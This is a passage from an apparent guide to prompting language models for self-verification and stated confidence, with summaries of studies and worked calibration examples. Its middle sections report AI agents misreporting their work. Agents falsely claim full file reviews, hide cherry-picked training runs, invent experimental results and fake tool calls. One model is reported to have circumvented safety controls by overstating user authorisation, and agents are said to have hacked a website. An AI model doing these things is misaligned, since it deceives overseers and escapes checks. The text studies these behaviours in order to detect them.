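| Task | Tool | First answer | Review without the tool | Review with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | Search | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | Search | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA, questions that link facts | Search | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
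| GSM8K, math problems | Python | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP, math problems | Python | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP, math problems with tables | Python | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Prompts that led to a toxic text at least once in 25 tries (lower is better) | Toxicity ratings | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Across the three sets of factual questions, the review added an average of 6.7 points with search and 1.5 without it. Extra attempts don't explain the larger gain, because a majority vote over ten answers scored well below the search-based review on AmbigNQ (52.6%) and HotpotQA (35.8%), though it did just as well on TriviaQA.

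The Python interpreter contributed much less. On TabMWP, 12 of the 14 points came from reviewing the program without running it again, probably because the interpreter shows when a program crashes but not when it calculates the wrong quantity. If a problem asks for the price after a discount and the program calculates the discount, it will still run without an error. Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, but their results support this far more for factual questions than for programs.

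The fall in toxicity is the largest effect in the table and the hardest to interpret, because Perspective API both provided the feedback and scored the final text. Revision stopped once the toxicity score fell below 10%. The experiment shows that ChatGPT could revise text to get a low toxicity score from Perspective API, but human readers might have judged the texts differently.

A model that reviews its answers using search can still replace right answers with wrong ones. For example, a search may return a passage about a different person with the same name and lead the model to abandon a correct answer. When the researchers used the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, accuracy on AmbigNQ reached 69.6%, 7.6 points higher than when the model reviewed every answer.

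The usual alternative is retrieval, in which software or the model looks up passages before answering. Gou and colleagues compared their method with ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, giving both the same search tool. ReAct scored 63.7% on TriviaQA, nine points below ChatGPT without search. On HotpotQA it scored 39.1%, which was better than ChatGPT without search. Looking things up first helped when the model lacked the facts, but it could hurt when the model could already answer correctly and the search returned a poor passage. Search tools have improved since 2023, so the loss may be smaller today.

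### Asking for a quotation

A prompt can also tell the model to quote its source before making a claim. A quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase because software can search the source for the exact words. But this search doesn't show whether the words support the claim.

Suppose a shop's policy reads, "Refunds are available within 30 days of delivery." A model quotes this sentence correctly but then tells a customer that the deadline is 30 days after purchase. An automatic search would find the quotation in the policy, even though the claim is wrong. In GopherCite, the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), software confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the source, and people separately judged whether it supported the answer.

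Some prompts ask for quotations without supplying a source. *According to* (2023) found that telling a model to answer according to a source such as Wikipedia raised the share of its output that exactly matched its training data. The model quotes from memory, without looking anything up. The effect can be small. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), such an instruction raised Llama 2 7B's quoting score from 34.9 to 36.2, while training the model to quote raised it to 54.5.

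Software can rule out invented quotations by building the answer only from passages it copies from the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about research papers. Choosing the right passage was still difficult. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and unnecessary words, the best language model scored 48.7, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 53.6.

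None of these studies compared quoting before a claim with quoting after it. Asking for the quotation first still makes sense, because the model can then base its claim on the quoted words. If the claim comes first, the model may look for a passage that seems to fit it.

The methods differ in what they check:

| Method | New information | What it really checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
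| Chain-of-Verification | None | Whether the model gives the same fact when asked separately | A false fact that the model gives every time |
| Search | A passage from a web page | Whether the claim agrees with that passage | A passage that is wrong, outdated or about something else |
| Running a program | An error message or a result | Whether the program runs, and what it returns | A program that solves the wrong problem |
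| Quoting from memory | None | Nothing, unless someone looks up the quotation | An invented or misremembered source |
| Quoting from a supplied document | The exact words, placed next to the claim | Whether the words are in the document | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |

### Answers that look checked

A prompt can make a model show all the signs of checking a claim without actually checking it. Yin (2026) tested this in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* by giving models flawed reports to evaluate. In one report, an app team announced that its users were extremely satisfied, based on a survey that only 0.32% of them had answered. Among respondents, 89% used the app daily, compared with 22% of all users.

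One prompt asked only for a conclusion. Another set out seven steps, including making a prediction, checking data quality, verifying key results by a second method and stating the conclusion's limits. Across four models of three to 32 billion parameters, all 60 answers to the seven-step prompt had the section headings Yin was looking for, and none of the 60 answers to the plain prompt did. But only one answer in each group contained a real diagnostic check.

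In the seven-step group, that check was a margin of error for the average satisfaction score. The model got the arithmetic slightly wrong, and the main problem, that active users were heavily overrepresented, wouldn't have shown up even in the right figure. Another answer included no formal check but usefully recommended adding failed startups to a different report, which had studied only successful ones. Yin used three tasks, older models and two AI raters, so the exact counts may not carry over to other settings. The result is still a clear example of a surface technique, since the headings changed completely with no change in the checking.

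Yin also tested requests that lacked necessary evidence, such as "My model performs poorly. How do you think I should improve it?" The instructions told the models to ask for the missing information and give no advice until they had it. When a model asked, software replied that no more information was available and told it to continue. The 7-billion-parameter model still withheld an answer in 11 of 15 cases, the 14-billion model in none and the 32-billion model in five, so a model that asks for evidence may still answer without it.

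### Claiming to have read every file

Newer and much more capable models also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped their review. One task was to find security problems in a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's input limit.

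The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent's tools had returned. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in that record. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those, falsely claimed a full review | Of those, didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
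| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

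Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to read more files but didn't make the reports reliable. When delegated reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports hid this, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably lead agents to make false claims. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents misreport ordinary work. They do show that an agent's own report isn't enough to establish that it did all of a long, tedious job.

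One possible cause is training that rewards answers for looking successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. A firmly worded prompt may not help either. Halstead and Westover, who studied o3-mini, say that some requests often lead a model to claim work it hasn't done, and their example is a prompt insisting that the model carry out an algorithm exactly as written.

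Developers now report this behaviour themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. It also lists rare cases where the model got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems OpenAI found in coding work.

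A correct result doesn't prove that an agent's report on its work is accurate. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completion from every model it tested, even in runs that passed all the task's requirements. Some agents reported that all checks had passed when their own figures were below the required level.

### Research write-ups that leave out the failures

A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

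Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models had reported better results, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores typically vary by about one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

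Both models' work records showed that they recognised the problem. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that they did little or drew on existing work. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of automating the research.

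A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but its write-up didn't mention the human method. Its training data probably included that method, and it searched for the method's name in the code it had been given. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of the misreporting was deliberate, but a reader would be misled either way.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two other studies that found this problem. In one, coding agents produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases the researchers inspected. In the other, which covered 114 integrity failures, most involved agents reporting work they had never done or numbers that contradicted their own records.

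### Making the check visible

The most useful change to a prompt is to ask for the evidence a check would produce. A model told to "verify your claims" may just write that it has verified them. For claims based on a document, a better instruction would be: "Before each claim, quote the sentence that supports it and give the page number. If there isn't one, write 'no source found'." The "no source found" option gives the model an acceptable way to report that it found no supporting sentence.

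Someone then has to look at the evidence:

| Report | Evidence to require | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 files." | The log of files opened | Compare it with the contents of the folder, and see how much of each file the agent read. |
| "The contract allows this." | The exact clause and its number | Find it in the contract and read the definitions and exceptions. |
| "I confirmed this online." | The address and the relevant passage | Open the page and check that it covers the same person, product or date. |
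| "All tests pass." | The command and its full output | Count the tests that ran, and see whether any were skipped. |
| "The new method scored two points higher." | The results of every run | Compare the averages, not only the best runs. |

Evidence of a tool's result should come from the software that ran the tool, because a model can write a convincing test result without running anything. Even a log is reliable only if the agent can't change it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 records from the incident.

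A real test can also be wrong. In the experiments for *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), AI models wrote tests for software that other models had built. The researchers counted 323 tests as invalid because they failed even on a correct program. They later found that 282 of these had failed because their own program had not supplied the inputs that some test functions needed. This kind of fault would show up in the error messages but not in a count of passes and failures.

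Nobody can inspect everything an agent does in a long task, but checking a random sample of its claims is a good way to find out whether it often misreports its work. If an agent makes 200 claims and 20 are false, checking 20 at random gives a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only four are false, the chance falls to about one in three, so a claim that could cause serious harm if false needs its own check.

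## Asking a model to state its confidence

Nobody can check every claim a model makes, and the model's stated confidence often doesn't show which answers are most likely to be wrong. Many chat models report high confidence on almost every question, and changing the prompt mostly raises or lowers the figures. Reasoning models do better, and even a rough figure can be useful once someone has compared it with the model's record on questions with known answers.

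### Three measures of confidence

Researchers mostly judge stated confidence by three measures:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE):** Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more, so 0 is perfect.
- **Brier score:** Take the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.
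- **AUROC:** This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 95% confidence and seven are right. Each right answer contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, so:

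Brier score = (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 ≈ 0.27

If the model changes its stated confidence to 70% for all ten answers, its Brier score falls to 0.21 and its calibration is perfect, because seven of the ten are right. But the user still can't tell which three are wrong.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten answers | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
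| 90% for the seven right answers, 20% for the three wrong ones | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1 |

The bottom row has a worse ECE than the middle one, but it is the only one from which a user could tell which answers to check. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

The example also shows how "be less confident" can be a surface technique. Suppose this instruction lowers every figure by 25 points. It appears to work on these ten answers, but on an easier set, where the model is right 19 times out of 20, it turns an accurate 95% into 70%. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.25 and the Brier score from 0.05 to 0.11. The instruction gives the model no information about which answers are wrong or how hard the questions are, so it helps only where the model happens to be about 25 points too confident.

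SteerConf, a more elaborate version of this idea, asks for confidence under several prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident in tone, and combines the replies. Its results have been equally uneven. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested it on competition math problems with three small models. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.36 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.35 to 0.24 for Mistral 7B, but rose from 0.15 to 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B.

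### Stated confidence and internal probabilities

The probability a model assigns to its chosen option on a multiple-choice question is a measure of its internal confidence. Most users never see this probability. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the confidence that 30 open models stated on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

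Across eight sets of classification questions, the correlation between stated and internal confidence on individual questions averaged only 0.135, so stated confidence accounts for about 2% of the variation in internal confidence. Averaging each model's confidence over a whole set of questions first gave a correlation of 0.48. A user deciding whether to trust one answer needs the correlation for individual questions, which is much weaker than a chart of averages would suggest.

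Internal probabilities can be wrong too. On a task about funny misspellings of film and artist names, the models' stated confidence agreed fairly well with their internal probabilities, even though they often chose the wrong option. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. Models trained to follow instructions were less well calibrated than base models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

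The researchers then put short remarks before the questions, using three of the models:

| Added text | Average stated confidence, out of 10 | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise, such as "You are a genius" | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster | 8.65 | 0.18 |
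| An instruction to report the internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Even criticism made the models report more confidence. The increases were at most 0.4 on a ten-point scale, but praise and criticism also cut the correlation roughly in half. The instruction to report internal probabilities had no significant effect, so telling a model what kind of figure to report doesn't necessarily improve the figure it gives.

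Removing the request for confidence barely changed accuracy. For the instruction-tuned models, accuracy adjusted for guessing was 36.7% with the request and 37.0% without it. Asking for confidence therefore seems to do little harm, but it doesn't make a model answer more carefully.

The examples in a prompt can make stated confidence less informative. When two worked examples showed the same confidence score, models tended to give similar scores to every question. A very high score in an example raised later scores, often to between 8 and 10. Prompts that show a model how to format its confidence should therefore avoid using "Confidence: 95%" in every example.

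Stated confidence that is too high can still help to rank answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy was 78.3% when each vote was weighted by a stated confidence score from 0 to 10, and 75.3% with only three levels of confidence. All three methods used 16 answers, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gain. The experiment was small and used only one model.

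### What reasoning adds to confidence

Reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models do. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence in the answer and chose one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test.

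Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5's stated confidence fell in the bands around 85% and 95% for more than 80% of its answers. A reasoning model built on it used a wider range of confidence levels, but rarely went below 55%.

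The total of 33 may be unreliable, because the published results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking turned on, are identical to three decimal places on every test. This is probably a copying error, and it could affect six of the 36 comparisons. If the Qwen3 figures are the wrong ones, the study also loses its cleanest comparison, between the same model with thinking on and off.

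Yoon and colleagues stopped each rationale at every 10% of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level. On two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the rationale went on. The ordinary models' calibration did not improve steadily, and for some models it got worse.

The researchers also removed parts of one reasoning model's rationales before asking it for a final answer and its confidence:

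| What the model received | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rationale | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 |
| No reasoning about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 |
| No hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 |
| No alternative answers or changes of course | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 |
| No rationale | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 |

Removing the part of the rationale in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference, so "Think carefully about how confident you are" is probably a weak instruction. Removing the alternatives the model had considered did far more damage. Some of that damage may come from the editing itself, because cutting every doubt from a rationale leaves a one-sided case for the answer.

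Without hedges, the model mostly stated its confidence as either 95% or 65%. It became overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A prompt can produce some of the same benefit. The researchers gave three ordinary models three worked examples in which a reasoning model considered alternatives and changed course. Every measure of calibration improved on both sets of questions, while accuracy changed by no more than about three points. GLM-4 improved most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.15 to 0.03. The other two models' ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and from 0.12 to 0.10. AUROC also rose, meaning the models' confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, so the prompt changed more than the surface.

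### Whether more thinking causes overconfidence

A study from the same year appears to contradict these results. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high. Models saw the statement without its label and had to guess the label.

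The researchers varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on thinking. Without thinking, it guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly, and its confidence ratings were 6% too high on average. A budget of 64 to 192 tokens raised accuracy to as much as 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens. With 384 tokens, the ratings were 21.3% too high. On a second set, about whether substances and exposures cause cancer, the ratings went from 15.6% too high to 35.6% too high with 320 tokens.

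The most important difference between the studies is that Yoon and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be right, while Lacombe and colleagues asked them how sure scientists were of a climate claim. A model could choose "very high" while being unsure of that choice, and nobody asked how sure it was. The climate study therefore measures whether a model overestimates the strength of scientific evidence, which is a different skill from recognising its own errors.

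One study compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while the other changed the thinking budget of a single model. Their results are easier to reconcile where their methods are most similar. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to a finished rationale to make models continue, calibration didn't reliably improve. Training a model to consider alternatives seems to help it judge its answers, but simply giving it more tokens may not.

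Search helped far more than thinking on the climate statements, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. However, the original reports print the confidence label in brackets after each statement, so the model could have found the label itself by searching. The result is good evidence that looking up an answer works better than guessing, but weaker evidence that search helps a model weigh scientific findings.

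### Rating an answer separately

Most people ask for an answer and a confidence level in the same prompt. Miao and Ungar found signs that this distorts the stated confidence. They showed that a model's internal state, before it answers, can predict how often it will get a question right. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between this prediction and actual accuracy was 0.80. The internal state therefore contains much better information about the model's chances than its stated confidence conveys.

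They then compared two patterns in the model's internal state, one associated with high stated confidence and the other with high accuracy. They measured the match on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). When the model rated its chances without solving the problem, the match rose to 0.26. When it rated its chances and solved the problem in one response, the match fell as low as −0.63.

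Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but their combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model had written no reasoning when it stated its confidence. The result suggests that preparing to solve a problem can interfere with the rating, at least in models of seven or eight billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about the more usual order, in which the rating comes last. Yoon and colleagues tested reasoning models that solved questions and rated their answers in the same exchange, and found them fairly well calibrated.

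The researchers corrected most of the problem by reading the internal prediction and adjusting the model's internal state until its stated confidence matched. This reduced the ECE to between 0.03 and 0.11. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone using a chat application can't do it.

A user can more easily change who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same questions and answers in two formats. In one, the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. In the other, it was part of the user's message. The researchers measured confidence in three ways:

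| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer, in points | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The probability it assigned to the word "true" when asked if the answer was correct | 15.8 | 0.10 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 0.18 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with 11.2 points of extra confidence when it gave percentages. Chen and colleagues similarly found that models were more likely to point out a planted mistake when it didn't appear in their own reasoning.

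The improvement in calibration needs a more cautious reading. In the main test, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so exactly three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model hadn't chosen most of the answers presented as its own. With so many wrong answers, lowering confidence in every answer will reduce the ECE, as restating every answer at 70% did in the ten-answer example. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear general separation between the confidence levels for right and wrong answers.

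The difference did persist on math problems and open-ended questions, where it averaged about 8 to 20 points. Presenting a model's answer as someone else's is therefore a reasonable way to reduce overconfidence, but it is less certain whether this helps the model pick out its mistakes.

The same experiment offers a way to use a model as its own verifier, which is to read the probability it assigns to "true" rather than ask it for a percentage. When the answer was in its usual place as the model's reply, this method gave a lower ECE for all six models. For Llama 3.1 70B, ECE was 0.11 with this method and 0.41 when the researchers asked for a percentage. Some developers can obtain these probabilities through a model's programming interface. As with Chain-of-Verification, though, the model may confirm its own false belief.

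### Letting the model decline to answer

Stated confidence is most useful if a low value triggers some action. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use internal confidence to decide when not to answer. GPT-4o was given 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then the same questions with a fifth option to decline.

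| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had to answer | 637 | 363 | – |
| It could decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |

GPT-4o's internal confidence in the first round predicted whether it would decline to answer in the second much better than the question's difficulty did. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers altered the internal state of another model, Gemma 3 27B. It declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed it strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

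So internal confidence does drive the decision to answer or decline, but GPT-4o didn't use it very well. By declining, it avoided 229 wrong answers but lost 337 right ones, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Part of the problem was the prompt, which included advice to play safe and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o's internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Using software to set a cut-off on those probabilities would probably have worked much better than leaving the choice to the model.

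Models also follow a stated threshold loosely, so telling one to answer only if it is 80% sure doesn't ensure that it applies an 80% standard. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than *T* per cent confident, and varied *T*. When its internal confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, though it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the team had to find a different wording for it.

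The four models in the main analysis also stated their confidence in a separate call, after being shown the question and their earlier answer. Stated confidence was worse than internal confidence at separating right from wrong answers, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for internal confidence. So a model's stated confidence can reflect something that influences its behaviour and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

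### Training models to know when they are wrong

Training improves self-assessment much more than prompting does. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards, on topics absent from the training data. Part of the increase may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers asked the models to state a number before training but read the prediction directly from their internal state afterwards.

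On topics far from the training data, the models had mostly learned to predict whether they would choose the same option every time, rather than whether that option was correct. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with this consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

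Consistent answers are often accurate, because a model that knows an answer will keep giving it. But if a model always picks the same wrong drug for a condition, its answers are perfectly consistent and its trained confidence may be high. Yax and colleagues found many questions in the medical set that were answered consistently but wrongly. Asking a model the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree has the same limitation.

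### Forecasting prompts

A forecast is a stated confidence about something that hasn't happened yet, and the Brier score is a standard way to judge it. Forecasting is a hard test for prompts because nobody knows the answer when the model responds.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most made almost no difference compared with a minimal prompt. Instructions that mentioned base rates helped slightly. A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, such as the share of announced mergers that go through. Forecasts got clearly worse when models were told to use Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an initial probability and updates it with each piece of evidence.

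One possible reason is that a Bayesian update needs numbers the model has to invent. Suppose a merger initially has a 20% chance of failing, or odds of 1 to 4. The model reads that a regulator has concerns and estimates that this is three times as likely if the merger is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If it then reads a second article about the same concerns and multiplies by three again, the calculation still looks rigorous, but it counts the same news twice and raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%.

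AI forecasting has improved greatly since those experiments. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier. This progress doesn't show that prompts now work better, because forecasting bots are usually systems that can also look up news and combine several forecasts. Asking for a base rate is still reasonable, but a newer model with access to current information is likely to improve a forecast more.

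### Using stated confidence

For a process that runs many times, the evidence favours asking for confidence in a separate call. The prompt can present the question with "a proposed answer", ask for the most plausible alternative, and then ask for the probability that the proposed answer is right. This approach uses two findings: considering alternatives helps, and models state lower confidence in answers that aren't their own. None of these studies tested the full combination, so it needs testing on questions that weren't used to write the prompt.

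The user also has to decide how confident is confident enough. If a right answer is worth one unit and a wrong one costs four, answering pays only when:

chance of being right > cost / (cost + benefit) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

A model's actual chance of being right may be far from the confidence it states. In an example with invented figures, a company tries its prompt on 200 past customer questions with known answers.

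| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 80 | 74 | 92.5% |
| 85–94% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Below 85% | 40 | 18 | 45% |

A cut-off at a stated confidence of 80% would let through the middle group, which is right only 75% of the time. The company should set the cut-off at 95% and send the other questions to a person. The model would then answer 80 questions and get 6 wrong, for a net gain of 74 − 4 × 6 = 50 in the company's units. Answering all 200 would produce 48 mistakes and a net loss of 40.

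Software should apply the cut-off, since models follow instructions to apply one only loosely. The groups can also help decide which answers to send back for review. If nearly all the answers fall into one group, no cut-off will help, and the company needs another signal, such as agreement between repeated answers or a check against a source. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the kind of question, because a stated 95% may then correspond to a different accuracy.

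## Testing whether a gain is real

A prompt that seems to raise accuracy by 15 points may do no better than asking the plain question a few times. Six checks catch the most common causes of a misleading gain.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare with the best simple prompt. | The old prompt was holding the model back. |
| Make sure the marking program can read every answer. | The new prompt changed only the answer format. |
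| Give both methods the same compute. | The gain came from extra attempts. |
| Count the questions whose result changed. | The gain was luck. |
| Reword the prompt and the questions. | The gain depends on one exact wording. |
| Try a placebo prompt. | The gain came from the prompt's length or layout. |

### A fair baseline

A new prompt should have to beat the best prompt that a sensible user would already have tried. Pushkin and colleagues tested three simple options on GSM8K:

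| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral's developer also used worked examples when it reported 77.1% at release. Worked examples are a weak baseline for Mathstral, and the bare question is a weak baseline for Llama, so a fair test should include all three options.

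The researchers give 83.4% as Qwen's best result with the data set's examples, but their full results include one of 87.6%. The examples therefore lowered Qwen's best score by about one point, not five, and the evidence against them comes mainly from Mathstral.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked examples mainly teach capable models how to format an answer. The team asked models to put the final answer in a box, but a widely used testing framework graded the last number in the response instead. With this error, prompts with examples scored higher than prompts without them. After the team fixed it, the prompts without examples scored higher.

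The team also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Under the original marking, accuracy fell as they masked more, but keeping the phrase "So the answer is" preserved some of the benefit. This fits an older finding by Kojima and colleagues that multiple-choice examples about everyday knowledge helped a model with multiple-choice algebra but helped much less with problems that had numerical answers.

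After the correction, examples still improved the reasoning of older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every prompt in the study, including those without examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the results don't show that written steps are unnecessary.

### Reading the answers

With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% or 86.9%, depending only on how a program read the answer. This was part of a larger pattern. In each row below, Pushkin and colleagues marked the same solutions in two ways.

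| Worked examples | Program looks for a number after four hash signs | Model gives the number alone in a follow-up | Answers the first method couldn't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 4.6% |

Adding 15 more examples raised accuracy by 78 points under the first method because Qwen learned from them to write the hash signs. Accuracy fell slightly under the second method.

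Anyone comparing two prompts should therefore count the unreadable answers under each and read a sample of the answers marked wrong. Testing the marking program on answers known to be right also helps. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, did this for all 1,819 problems in two math tests, writing each correct answer in six formats. The program accepted every one. A program that also accepts wrong answers would pass this check, so the check should include some wrong answers too.

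Another language model, used as the marker, can give credit for technical vocabulary alone. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) studied a prompt that tells a model to subject its own code to severe tests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the substance of each response out of 20. It gave 10 points to a response that contained the prompt's technical labels but no code or procedure, while genuine responses to the same version of the prompt averaged 14. A self-monitoring prompt usually adds such labels, so an answer key or a working test is a much safer way to mark the answers.

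### Matching the compute

The simplest use of extra compute is a majority vote over several answers to the same question. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly. With three independent votes, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

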